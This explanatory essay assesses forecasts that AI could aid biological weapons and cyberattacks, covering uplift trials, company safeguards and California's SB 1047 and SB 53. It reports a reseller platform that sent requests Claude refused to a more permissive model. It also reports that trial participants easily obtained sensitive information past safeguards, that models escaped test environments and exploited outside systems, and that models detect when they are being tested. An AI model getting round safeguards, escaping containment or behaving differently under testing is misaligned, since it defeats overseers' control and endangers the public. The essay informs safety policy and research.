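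Both studies also tested models from 2023, while Amodei's forecast was about models two years later. GPT-4 apparently didn't help a lot, but that didn't settle whether his forecast was right.

### Does a would-be attacker need information or practice?

Sceptics mainly argued that attackers mostly lack skill, which a chatbot can't give them. Specialists call this skill *tacit knowledge*, which people learn by doing and find hard to write down. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley had described the history of past weapons programmes in her book *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), and she also cited it against the warning about toxic molecules.

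Terrorists have had less success with biological weapons than states have. Mouton and colleagues cite a database that records 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years, only 36 of which involved a biological weapon. At least half of those killed nobody. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had more money and scientific training than most terrorist groups, but its biological attacks failed.

Both sides can use Aum as an example, though. Mouton and colleagues attribute its failure to poor understanding of the bacterium it was using, and a good chatbot might well have helped with that. If the cause was careless work or bad management, a chatbot would have helped much less. The case is not documented well enough to show which explanation is right.

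SecureBio, a non-profit that Esvelt co-founded to prevent catastrophic pandemics, published a direct reply in October 2026. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026), its scientists argue that the term lumps together skills that take very different amounts of time to learn:

| Skill | Estimated time to learn |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
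| Carrying out a written procedure correctly | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

They accept that a novice's lack of expert judgement is a real barrier, but say the simplest route to causing harm needs only basic laboratory skills, which many students acquire. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related subjects in 2022. About 7,500 students, some still at school, enter an international competition in engineering biology each year.

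The table is useful, but those students had teachers, equipment and no reason to hide. The argument also depends heavily on the claim that the simplest route needs only basic skills. Jia and colleagues can hardly prove this in public, because they would have to describe the route.

### The argument about motives

Other critics thought the warnings were convenient for the companies that gave them. If chatbots can help make weapons, publishing an open-weight model looks reckless, and companies that sell access to their models have less competition. In October 2023 Yann LeCun of Meta accused Amodei and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind of lobbying to capture the regulation of AI. He said a few companies would end up controlling the technology.

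That month, Esvelt and colleagues tested a version of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, whose safeguards had been removed by further training. Some participants got nearly all the key information they needed to obtain a dangerous virus. The researchers concluded that releasing the weights of more capable models would be dangerous. But the study again had no comparison group that used only the internet, which gave critics more to object to.

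Amodei's testimony only partly fits the accusation. He mentioned open models briefly, as one of three ways around a careful company's safeguards, along with stealing a model and building one from scratch. His main proposal, that every new model should have to pass safety tests before release, would have applied to Anthropic too. He told the senators that this requirement might slow AI development substantially. Compulsory tests would still be harder on a company that gives its models away, because it can't add a safeguard to copies that people have already downloaded.

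LeCun's employer had the opposite commercial interest. Motives don't show whether a chatbot can help somebody grow a virus, but they are a good reason to ask for outside evidence, and in 2023 there was hardly any. The dispute mattered in practice because legislators had begun to cite such warnings, most prominently in California.

### The models catch up with the virologists

In April 2025 SecureBio and its partners published the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about practical problems that come up when virology experiments go wrong. Each question lists several statements, and an answer counts only if it picks out all the true ones and none of the false ones. Virologists who answered questions in their own specialities and could search the internet got about 22% right, while OpenAI's o3 model got about 44%. As Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM Novice Uplift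 on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, the model did better than 94% of the virologists.

This weakened part of the argument about tacit knowledge, because a model correctly answered many questions that experts had written to cover things that are hard to look up. But an expert had described each problem clearly and in the right technical language. A novice may not notice that anything has gone wrong, or may be unable to explain it.

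In May Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3, than it had used before. They included software that detects and blocks dangerous biological content in conversations, and better protection against theft of the model. Anthropic said it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological weapons, though it had not established that the model was dangerous. In Anthropic's own trial, people using Opus 4 to plan how to acquire a biological weapon scored about two and a half times as high as people using only the internet, but each group had only about eight to ten people.

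OpenAI followed in July, when it released ChatGPT agent, a model that could carry out tasks on a computer. The company said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but would treat it as if it could. By 2025 the two companies were in effect treating a model as dangerous unless tests showed it was safe, whereas in 2024 OpenAI had looked for evidence of danger.

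Anthropic wrote in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) that its 2025 models had clearly been well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. This is consistent with its decision about Opus 4, because in 2025 it was worried that novices would recreate known weapons and was confident that experts would learn little from the model. By 2026 it had lost that confidence, and it restricted a much wider range of biological questions in its newer models, particularly Claude Fable 5. These restrictions also affect ordinary researchers.

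Many experts now consider the danger serious. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 AI experts in late 2025. On average, the experts gave AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, even if governments and companies took practical precautions. That estimate isn't specific to biological weapons, since it also covers hacking, and an attack that cost $100 billion and killed nobody would count as a catastrophe.

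### Novices at a computer

The 2024 trials had found small or doubtful effects. In 2025, researchers at the data company Scale AI, SecureBio and several universities repeated them with better models, using eight sets of biological problems that people could solve at a computer. Ten participants had backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy. The other 47 had scientific or technical training and could program, but had little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Participants could spend up to 13 hours on the longest tasks.

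With chatbots, the novices were 4.16 times as accurate as with the internet alone, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The effect was much larger than in the earlier trials, and chance can't easily explain it. Experts had also attempted four of the problem sets without AI, and novices with chatbots did better than them on three.

The chatbots often did even better on their own. People ignored good advice or asked the wrong things, which suggests that Zhang and colleagues measured the novices' skill with chatbots as much as the chatbots' knowledge. About 90% of participants said they had little trouble getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. Only 11% of participants used Opus 4, so this is little evidence about Anthropic's stricter protections, but it reflects poorly on the industry as a whole.

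All the work was done on computers, so it did not address the sceptics' main argument. Researchers had already begun to move their studies into the laboratory. *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues, 2024) reported that Los Alamos National Laboratory had started in July 2024 to assess how well GPT-4o helped people with standard experimental tasks. The first large public trial with novices took place a year later.

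### Novices in a laboratory

Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked four hours a day in a real laboratory on tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that researchers commonly use. The participants received training only in safety and in using chatbots, and had to work out for themselves which materials they needed.

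Active Site randomly gave 77 of them access to the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the software that normally blocks dangerous biological questions. The other 76 had the internet, including YouTube, but no AI. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used which. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, reported the outcome in February 2026:

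| Result | With chatbots | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Biosecurity specialists and people with strong forecasting records had expected 27% of participants with chatbots to complete the core tasks, compared with 12% of those without. They overestimated both rates, and their estimate of the difference was far off.

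The first row is weak evidence because so few people finished. Active Site calculated that if chatbots had raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. When Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks, they estimated that chatbots made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned one, but it makes a very large effect unlikely for these models and these novices.

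The chatbot group also got further. It had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and its members learned to grow cells about six days sooner. But both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot, and people who used the chatbots more did no better than people who used them less.

The second row of the table shows that more than half of the novices managed to grow cells with no AI and no teacher. The researchers had expected this to be hard without a mentor, because it depends on clean technique and on recognising healthy cells by eye. The result is awkward for both sides because it supports the claim by Jia and colleagues that people can pick up basic skills within weeks, but also suggests that they can do so without a chatbot.

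### Bad advice or clumsy hands?

If a lack of hands-on experience had caused most of the failures, better models would make little difference. SecureBio and RAND therefore went back to the participants' conversations and notebooks. Their analysis, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), appeared in November.

They looked at one core task in which participants had to choose the right materials and method at the computer before doing anything by hand. In the original analysis, 56 people in the chatbot group had asked for the right materials and 12 of them (21%) succeeded, which made practical skill look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had also asked for wrong materials and then used those. Only 29 had both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt, and 12 successes out of 29 is a rate of 41%.

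Chatbots had often given bad advice about this choice. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 handle badly written questions better and no longer make several of the same mistakes. The researchers therefore think a new trial could find more uplift.

That is plausible, but 41% probably overstates practical skill. The people who chose correctly may already have been more careful or more able, so the others might have done worse in the lab even with perfect advice. More than half of the 29 failed anyway. A correct answer to an old question from a 2026 model also doesn't show that a novice could finish the task with its help.

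SecureBio led the virology test, helped to run the computer trial, published the reply on tacit knowledge and co-wrote the new analysis of Active Site's data. Its staff have relevant expertise, and the evidence they examined includes a trial that found little uplift. But much of the outside support for the warning comes from one small group that was already worried. Active Site also had a funder with a stake in the issue, the AI industry's Frontier Model Forum.

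### How the forecast turned out

Amodei was right about what models would know, and if anything slightly cautious. A model had outperformed most virologists on practical questions three months before the start of the period he predicted. Extrapolating from progress in chips and algorithms was a crude method, but his prediction was more accurate than the specialists' predictions of the results of Active Site's trial. The specialists had the harder task of predicting what people would do with the knowledge.

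His stronger phrase, about filling in *all* the missing pieces, was not true for novices in the summer of 2025. In Active Site's laboratory trial, 60 chatbot users got as far as requesting materials for the task that SecureBio and RAND examined, and 27 of them used the wrong ones. The trial also left out obtaining supplies and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do without being noticed. The models of mid-2026 are harder to judge. They give better advice, and Anthropic no longer feels able to rule out that they would help even a sophisticated user. "Substantial risk" fairly describes that position, although Anthropic is assessing a risk that its own chief executive predicted.

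His condition about safeguards was only partly met, which makes the forecast harder to judge. Anthropic described one researcher who was planning work on a dangerous strain of bird flu and whose access its safeguards had limited to its weakest models. The company estimated that those models gave mostly clerical help. It had less success with a platform that resold Claude access to virologists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its service. The platform was built to send any request Claude refused to another company's more permissive model. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator was back within days.

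These were two of five biological cases that Anthropic published in September 2026, in what it believed was the first such disclosure by any company. None was an attack. All the users were working scientists, and Anthropic did not claim that any of them meant harm. The New York Times went further in its headline, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who had read the findings before publication, told the newspaper they were "chilling examples" of state weapons developers using AI.

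Gregory Koblentz, who studies biological weapons at George Mason University, disagreed. He told the physician Céline Gounder, for *Anthropic report* (2026), that no one could tell from the cases whether the research was connected to a weapons programme. The pathogens were existing threats to public health, and armies, including the American one, study infectious diseases to protect their soldiers. Some of the scientists had hidden their locations, but they may have just wanted the best tools available. Koblentz's reading is safer than Weber's, which outsiders can't check because Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries.

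Whoever is right, the users in these cases already had laboratories and years of training, while Amodei was concerned that AI would give the ability to people who lacked it.

The lack of a known attack by a novice is only weak evidence that he was wrong to worry. Thirty-six biological attacks in 50 years is an average of 0.72 a year. If attacks happened independently at that rate, about half of all years would have none, and about a quarter still would if AI doubled the rate. Attacks that kill large numbers of people are much rarer, so one year without one provides almost no information about them.

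The public also learns of such cases only when a company chooses to publish them. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, praised Anthropic for finding and reporting the five cases but pointed out that it had done so voluntarily. In September 2026, three years after the hearing, no federal policy required companies to test their models for such dangers.

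## California's SB 1047 and the use of forecasts in law

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to guard against mass-casualty weapons and major cyberattacks. No one was known to have caused such a disaster with an AI model, so the bill raised the question of whether a prediction can justify a legal duty. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, and a year later he signed a much weaker law.

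### Bletchley and Biden's executive order

Governments had accepted the prediction in late 2023, at least on paper. President Biden's executive order of 30 October required companies to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (single calculations, such as additions or multiplications) and to report the results of safety tests. The order targeted models that might help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction or automatically find software flaws for use in attacks. Outsiders estimated that training GPT-4 had taken about a fifth of that computation, so the order appeared to cover only future models.

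Two days later, 28 countries, including the United States and China, met at Bletchley Park in England for the first global summit on AI safety. They agreed in a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberately or by accident. The declaration named cybersecurity and biotechnology as particular concerns but set no binding rules.

### What the bill required

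Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The legal blog Inside Global Tech noted that the bill drew on concepts from Biden's order, and it used the same figure of 10^26 operations. To be covered under the final text, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a model also had to cost more than $100 million to train, at average market prices for cloud computing. The bill also applied to anyone who further trained a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million.

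Developers had to guard against "critical harms", which the bill defined as:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- the same level of damage from a model that acts with little human oversight and does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it
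- other harms of comparable severity.

Under the bill, a harm did not count if it came from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. This exclusion applied the idea of marginal risk. The bill also dealt with part of the baseline problem, because information available only from another covered model did not count as available elsewhere. A company could not excuse a dangerous model by pointing to a competitor's equally dangerous covered model, although it could still point to a smaller model that the bill did not cover.

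Before training a covered model, a developer would have to protect it against theft, be able to shut down every copy under its control, and write a safety plan and publish a redacted version. Before release, the developer would have to test whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and could not release it if the risk was unreasonable. Outside auditors would check compliance every year from 2026, and developers would have 72 hours to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general.

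If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat violation. If that computing cost $100 million, the maximum penalties would be $10 million and $30 million.

The bill required developers to take "reasonable care" but did not prescribe particular tests or safeguards. A court might eventually decide whether a developer had met that standard. This was a sensible way to write a law about dangers that nobody fully understood, but it left companies unsure what would be enough.

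### The case for and against

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, supported the bill. In August 2024 they and two other professors called it the "bare minimum for effective regulation" and complained that sandwich shops faced more rules than potentially catastrophic AI systems. They argued mainly from what later models might do. Wiener added that AI companies acknowledged the risks, and that nobody could enforce the companies' voluntary promises.

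Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued that developers cannot foresee every use of their models. She expected companies to stop publishing open-weight models for fear of being held responsible, and this would hurt the universities that rely on them. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* also lists Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, among the critics. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House of Representatives, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed" and cited Li.

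Li's objection was partly right. The duty to shut a model down applied only to copies the developer controlled, so developers would not have had to recall models that others had downloaded. But they would have had to take reasonable care over modified versions of their models, and a developer can't stop people from removing the safeguards once a model is public.

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who had led AI research at Google and the Chinese company Baidu, wanted the law to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology. He pointed out that an electric motor can drive a blender or guide a bomb, and that nobody holds the motor's manufacturer responsible for the bomb. Regulating uses works well for a hospital that uses AI to diagnose patients, because the hospital is easy to identify and regulate. It works less well for deliberate misuse, because people building a bomb won't apply for a licence,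 and the manufacturer may be the only party the law can regulate before the harm occurs.

Other critics objected to the evidence. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, complained that the bill focused on hypothetical dangers and neglected demonstrated ones, such as misinformation and discrimination. That describes its priorities fairly, but it doesn't follow that a law should wait until a danger is demonstrated, because the case for a precaution depends on how likely the harm is, how large it would be, and how burdensome the precaution is.

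Suppose a model has a 1% chance of enabling an attack that does $10 billion in damage, and safeguards halve that chance. The safeguards prevent $50 million in expected damage, so a company that spends $5 million on them benefits society, even though there was a 99% chance that no attack would have happened without them. But if the original chance was 0.01%, the same safeguards prevent only $500,000 in expected damage. Nobody had measured this probability in 2024. The early trials of biological uplift were too small to determine it and had little relevance to cyberattacks.

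Companies' interests only partly explained their positions. OpenAI said the bill would "stifle innovation and push talent out of California", according to the law firm Linklaters, and wanted Congress to handle the issue. Google and Meta also opposed the bill. Elon Musk supported it, although it would have covered his company, xAI, if xAI's models were large enough.

Anthropic asked for changes to the bill in July. It wanted the state to hold companies responsible after a catastrophe rather than enforce detailed practices beforehand, because nobody knew yet which practices worked. Amodei had taken a stronger position before the Senate in 2023, when he proposed mandatory tests before release. After legislators made many of the changes, Anthropic decided the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, though it still found some provisions "concerning or ambiguous", according to West Hawaii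 Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety bill* (2024).

The bill passed the Assembly 48 to 16 and the Senate 30 to 9 in late August, according to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. Twelve days earlier, he had asked at a software conference which risks of AI were demonstrable and which were hypothetical. But in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" and rejected the view that there was no problem to solve.

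He would not accept a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He didn't define this phrase, but it presumably means a forecast of where AI is heading. His position was therefore that legislators may act on predictions if the predictions are good enough. He did not say what finding would have satisfied him, so the bill's supporters could not know what evidence to present.

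In a statement on the California Senate website, Wiener called any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd". He also said the governor's office could have raised these concerns while there was still time to amend the bill.

Newsom also objected that the bill covered too little, because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous and the public might get a "false sense of security". At the same time, he considered it too broad, because it applied strict standards to a large model even when people used it for basic tasks.

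The objection about small models was itself a prediction, and the message gave no evidence for it. It was still reasonable, because the drug-discovery software that proposed toxic molecules in 2022 ran on an ordinary computer, and Biden's order had set a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological data. But the obvious remedy for a safety law that covers too few models is to extend it to more.

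The objection about basic tasks has the same weakness as Ng's. A model that helps one person with a recipe can help another plan an attack, and the developer can't know what each customer will ask for. The blogger Mowshowitz found the veto hard to reconcile with Newsom's statement that "safety protocols must be adopted", since the bill mainly required companies that spent $100 million on a model to adopt such protocols.

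### The change of tone in Washington and Paris

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Congress had never written the order's requirements into law, so the duty to report large models and their test results ended. Three days later, Trump issued a new order directing officials to review actions taken under the old one and remove obstacles to American leadership in AI.

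In February, political leaders met in Paris for the third summit in the series that had begun at Bletchley. Organisers renamed it the AI Action Summit and gave much more of the programme to investment and public benefits. The US vice-president, JD Vance, said, "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety." The United States and Britain declined to sign the final declaration. Britain said the text did not deal adequately with national security, while Vance mainly complained about excessive regulation.

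This change happened because politicians had changed their view of the disadvantages of caution, particularly in competition with China, not because of new evidence that AI was safer. In May, Anthropic tightened its safeguards against biological weapons when it released Claude Opus 4.

### The experts' view of evidence

On the day of the veto, Newsom promised his own study of AI's trajectory. According to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024), he was working on it with Li and other researchers. Li was one of the bill's best-known critics, and she helped lead the inquiry into what should replace it.

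The group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) in June. The report did not endorse or reject SB 1047, but its view of evidence was closer to Wiener's than to Lofgren's. It accepted historical comparisons, modelling and simulations as grounds for policy, as well as observed harm. It argued that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict reliably that one would do great damage.

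Forecasts had a firmer basis in this example than they do for AI. Physicists could calculate the energy of an explosion before the first test, but no comparable theory predicts how much a chatbot will help a terrorist. The experts acknowledged this uncertainty and focused on measures to reduce it. The Verge's *California is trying to regulate its AI giants* lists several, including protection for whistleblowers and legal protection for outside researchers who test models. The experts also advised against using computation alone to decide which models a law covers, though they considered it the best of the cost-based measures.

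Government Technology noted that the report appeared while Congress was considering a moratorium on state AI rules. Two weeks later, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from a spending bill, which left California's legislators free to try again to regulate AI.

### What SB 53 kept and dropped

Newsom signed Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, exactly a year after vetoing the first. It took effect in January 2026.

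| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models over 10^26 operations and $100 million | Developers of models over 10^26 operations, with more duties if yearly revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Harm in view | Mass casualties or $500 million in damage | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage |
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent the harm | Publish how the company assesses and manages the risk |
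| Unreasonably risky models | No release | No rule |
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2026 | None |
| Ability to shut models down | Required | Not required |
| Highest penalty | 10% of training computation cost, 30% for a repeat | $1 million per violation |

The penalty figure for SB 53 comes from the law firm Steptoe, and the other figures come from an analysis for the California Assembly. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of the yearly revenue of the smallest company subject to all of the law's duties. SB 53 did keep SB 1047's protection for whistleblowers and its requirement to report serious incidents, though the reports now go to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

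Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that legislators had weakened SB 53 after lobbying by the technology industry. An earlier version would have required outside audits from 2030 and set the revenue threshold at $100 million.

SB 53 rests on a forecast, just as SB 1047 did. When Newsom signed SB 53, no AI model was known to have helped cause 50 deaths in the way the law describes. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* is therefore wrong to praise it for addressing demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical harms. The two bills differ much more in the duties they impose than in the harms they address. Legislators were willing, on the strength of an uncertain prediction, to make companies publish their precautions, but not to make them legally responsible for taking enough. This fits the $50 million example,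 in which a cheaper precaution needs less evidence to justify it.

In *Trust but Verify*, a guide to applying SB 53, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) give another reason for starting with disclosure. They see the law as a way out of the evidence dilemma that Bengio and colleagues described, because it makes companies produce the information that later laws will need. This is a good argument if the companies' reports are accurate and somebody acts on them. However, SB 53 has no outside auditors to check the reports, and only legislators can act on them.

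### California reconsiders in 2026

By October 2026, New York and Illinois had followed California with similar laws, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a study from AEI, a conservative think tank. The study argues that compulsory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

*California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) describes two laws that Newsom signed in 2026 to create a supply of qualified AI auditors, neither of which requires developers to hire one. In September Newsom ordered officials to consider compulsory checks and emergency shutdowns. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced their recommendations on 18 November. These include state safety standards, independent testing throughout a model's development, and state power to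 order a shutdown. They would also let the state limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI.

These proposals restore much of SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, and in places go further. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut down their models, but it would not have given the new board the power to order a shutdown. Newsom said that California "isn't waiting until it is too late."

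He cited dozens of recent incidents in which models had escaped from test environments and exploited flaws in other organisations' systems. SB 1047 had already described this kind of event, though on a far larger scale, in its third critical harm, which concerned models acting with little human oversight. The incidents were not misuse, because nobody had asked the models to attack those systems. They are evidence that models can carry out such attacks, but not that criminals will use them successfully. OpenAI's own models had caused one of the incidents, and its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* was by then encouraging governments to "act urgently".

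On 7 December legislators introduced several bills. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, thinks one of them, AB 1, would bring SB 53 closer to what it should have been from the start. Another, SB 27, would limit how much computing power companies may use for AI research. Congress could still override them. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes a draft federal law that would suspend state rules on model development for three years.

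### Frontier models below the threshold

SB 1047 and SB 53 both rest on the assumption that the most dangerous models need more than 10^26 operations to train. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic published figures that undermine this assumption. In his reply to OpenAI's proposal on loss, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, were trained with less computation than that, and many with considerably less. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on LessWrong, an Anthropic researcher confirmed that the total includes reinforcement learning and other later training, which SB 53 also counts.

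SB 53 probably still covers Anthropic. The law applies to any developer that has trained even one model above the threshold, and Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of training runs, guessed in the discussion under backslashN's post that Anthropic's largest models had exceeded it. But developers must publish a safety report with a release only if the model is above the threshold, as the National Law Review explains. Anthropic publishes long reports on its smaller models anyway, but the law would not require a less willing company to do so. The law would not apply to a company that never trained a model above the threshold, however capable its models were.

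A fixed threshold becomes less useful as training methods improve, because the models that fall below it become more capable. If algorithms become twice as efficient each year, as Amodei told the Senate in 2023, a model that needed 10^26 operations in late 2023 would need an eighth as many in late 2026, or 1.25 × 10^25. If they become three times as efficient each year, it would need about 3.7 × 10^24.

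From 2027, a state agency would have updated SB 1047's computation threshold every year. But the agency could not have changed the $100 million minimum training cost, which would have risen only with inflation, even though computing tends to get cheaper. Suppose 10^18 operations cost $1.50 to rent. A model trained with 10^26 operations would then cost $150 million, and the bill would cover it. If the price fell by half, the same model would cost $75 million, and the bill would not cover it even if the agency lowered the computation threshold.

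An early version of SB 1047 avoided this problem by also covering models likely to perform as well as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. It would probably have covered many of the Claude models released in 2026. But developers would have had to predict a model's performance before training it, and start-ups feared that the rule would eventually cover cheap, ordinary models. Legislators removed the rule and added the cost condition.

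Computation remained the measure for the legal threshold because it is convenient. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* directs officials reviewing SB 53's definitions to prefer ones that are simple, that developers can apply before training, and that outsiders can check. Computation is simple, and developers can apply it before training because they have to plan how much to buy. It is harder for outsiders to check. Nesov had estimated that Anthropic's Opus 4 models used about three times the threshold, and lowered his estimate only after the company published its figures.

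The alternatives have their own problems. Revenue is easier to check, but a company's revenue doesn't determine whether its models are dangerous. Tests of what a model can do come closest to measuring danger, but developers can't run them until the model exists, and models can increasingly detect when they are being tested.

Newsom was therefore right in 2024 that a law aimed at the largest models could miss dangerous smaller ones, though he meant specialised models and the Claude models are general-purpose. SB 53, which he later signed, uses the same threshold and so has the same fault.

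Computation can still be a useful trigger if legislators use it to decide which models to test, and base the heavier duties on the results. A lower threshold would then do little harm. At $1.50 per 10^18 operations, training a model with 10^25 operations costs $15 million, far more than most universities and start-ups can afford. The European Union's AI Act already presumes that models above 10^25 operations pose a systemic risk, and lets officials add smaller models that are just as capable.

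California can't quickly change the computation threshold in its AI law. SB 1047 would have let officials revise the threshold themselves, but under SB 53 the state's Department of Technology can only recommend a new definition to the legislature. Its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027.

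## Early claims that AI could carry out cyberattacks

SB 1047 was partly about cyberattacks. By the time Newsom vetoed it in 2024, researchers had spent eight years testing whether software could break into other software without human help. Many security professionals still thought AI hacking was mostly hype, and they had good reasons given the evidence at the time.

### Programs against programs, then against people

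On 4 August 2016 the US defence research agency DARPA held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge in Las Vegas. Seven computer systems competed for about nine hours without human control. Each system looked for flaws in programs it had never seen, repaired its own copies, and tried to prove that its rivals' copies were still vulnerable. The match had 96 rounds and nearly $4 million in prizes, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Cyber Grand Challenge*. The systems relied mainly on fuzzing and on mathematical analysis of the paths a program can take. None used a large language model, the technology behind most later warnings.

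Mayhem, built by the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, won with 270,042 points against 262,036 for the runner-up, according to Communications of the ACM. The scoring multiplied a system's points by how well its programs kept running, so a repair that made a program run worse could lose more points than the flaw it fixed. Mayhem won despite serious trouble keeping its programs running partway through the contest. Mike Walker, who ran the contest for DARPA (2016), said it had given "clear proof of principle" that computers could defend software at machine speed.

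Mayhem then entered the human tournament at DEF CON, a hacker convention held in the same week, and finished last of 15 teams. It scored 72,047 points, compared with 113,555 for the winners and 73,368 for the team just above it. Legitimate Business Syndicate (2016), the group that ran the tournament, noted that Mayhem had been ahead of human teams many times during the game.

Mayhem came last, but less than 2% behind the next team, so its rank makes it look weaker than it was. However, the organisers had adopted DARPA's format so that Mayhem could take part. Programs in that format could make only seven kinds of request to the operating system, while ordinary programs can make hundreds. Mayhem had come close to some of the world's best hackers on simplified software, so the result left open how it would do on ordinary software.

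### Forecasts before ChatGPT

In late 2017 Chris Hankin, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, gave evidence to the House of Lords committee on AI. According to Imperial's *What does artificial intelligence mean for cyber security?*, he thought it might take defenders 10 to 15 years to extend the self-repair seen in DARPA's contest from single programs to whole systems. He suggested that AI cyber weapons might spread sooner, in about ten years, from governments to everyone else, as earlier hacking tools had.

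Hankin's ten years end in 2027. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described attackers who combined hacking software with "cheap, capable open models" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Hankin's timing was therefore good, but the tools were developed differently from how he had predicted. Companies trained the models for general use, and the hacking software was meant for security testers.

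Researchers at Georgetown University were more cautious about the near future in *Automating Cyber Attacks: Hype and Reality* (2020). They pointed out that attackers had automated much of their work for decades without machine learning, and asked what it would add at each stage of an attack. They expected it to help with particular tasks, such as tailored phishing, rather than transform hacking all at once.

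Finland's transport and communications agency commissioned a bolder forecast from the security company WithSecure. In *The security threat of AI-enabled cyberattacks*, Aksela, Marchal and colleagues (2022) thought that probably only advanced attackers, such as governments, were using AI at the time. They predicted that less skilled attackers would start using it within five years, by December 2027. This prediction looks right so far. They also wrongly predicted that conventional attacks would become obsolete, pushing criminals towards AI. Criminals have instead mostly used AI to carry out conventional attacks faster.

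### GPT-4 and fifteen known flaws

In April 2024, Fang, Bindu and colleagues at the University of Illinois reported in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* that, in experiments, GPT-4 could exploit 87% of a set of real software flaws with no human help. A *one-day vulnerability* is a publicly known flaw that some owners have not yet fixed on their systems.

The team took 14 flaws from the CVE database, a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, and one from an academic paper. Thieves had used a flaw like the one in the paper to take $50 million from a cryptocurrency exchange. All 15 were in software whose code is public, so the team could rebuild the vulnerable versions in an isolated environment without harming real users. The catalogue rated eight of them high or critical in severity.

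The researchers gave ten language models the same tools, including a web browser, web search and a way to write and run code. The program connecting each model to these tools was only 91 lines long. Each model got the catalogue's description of the flaw and instructions to be creative and not give up. The researchers then tested GPT-4 again without the description.

| Test | GPT-4 | Nine other models |
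|---|---|---|
| With description, at least one success in five attempts | 87% (13 of 15 flaws) | 0% |
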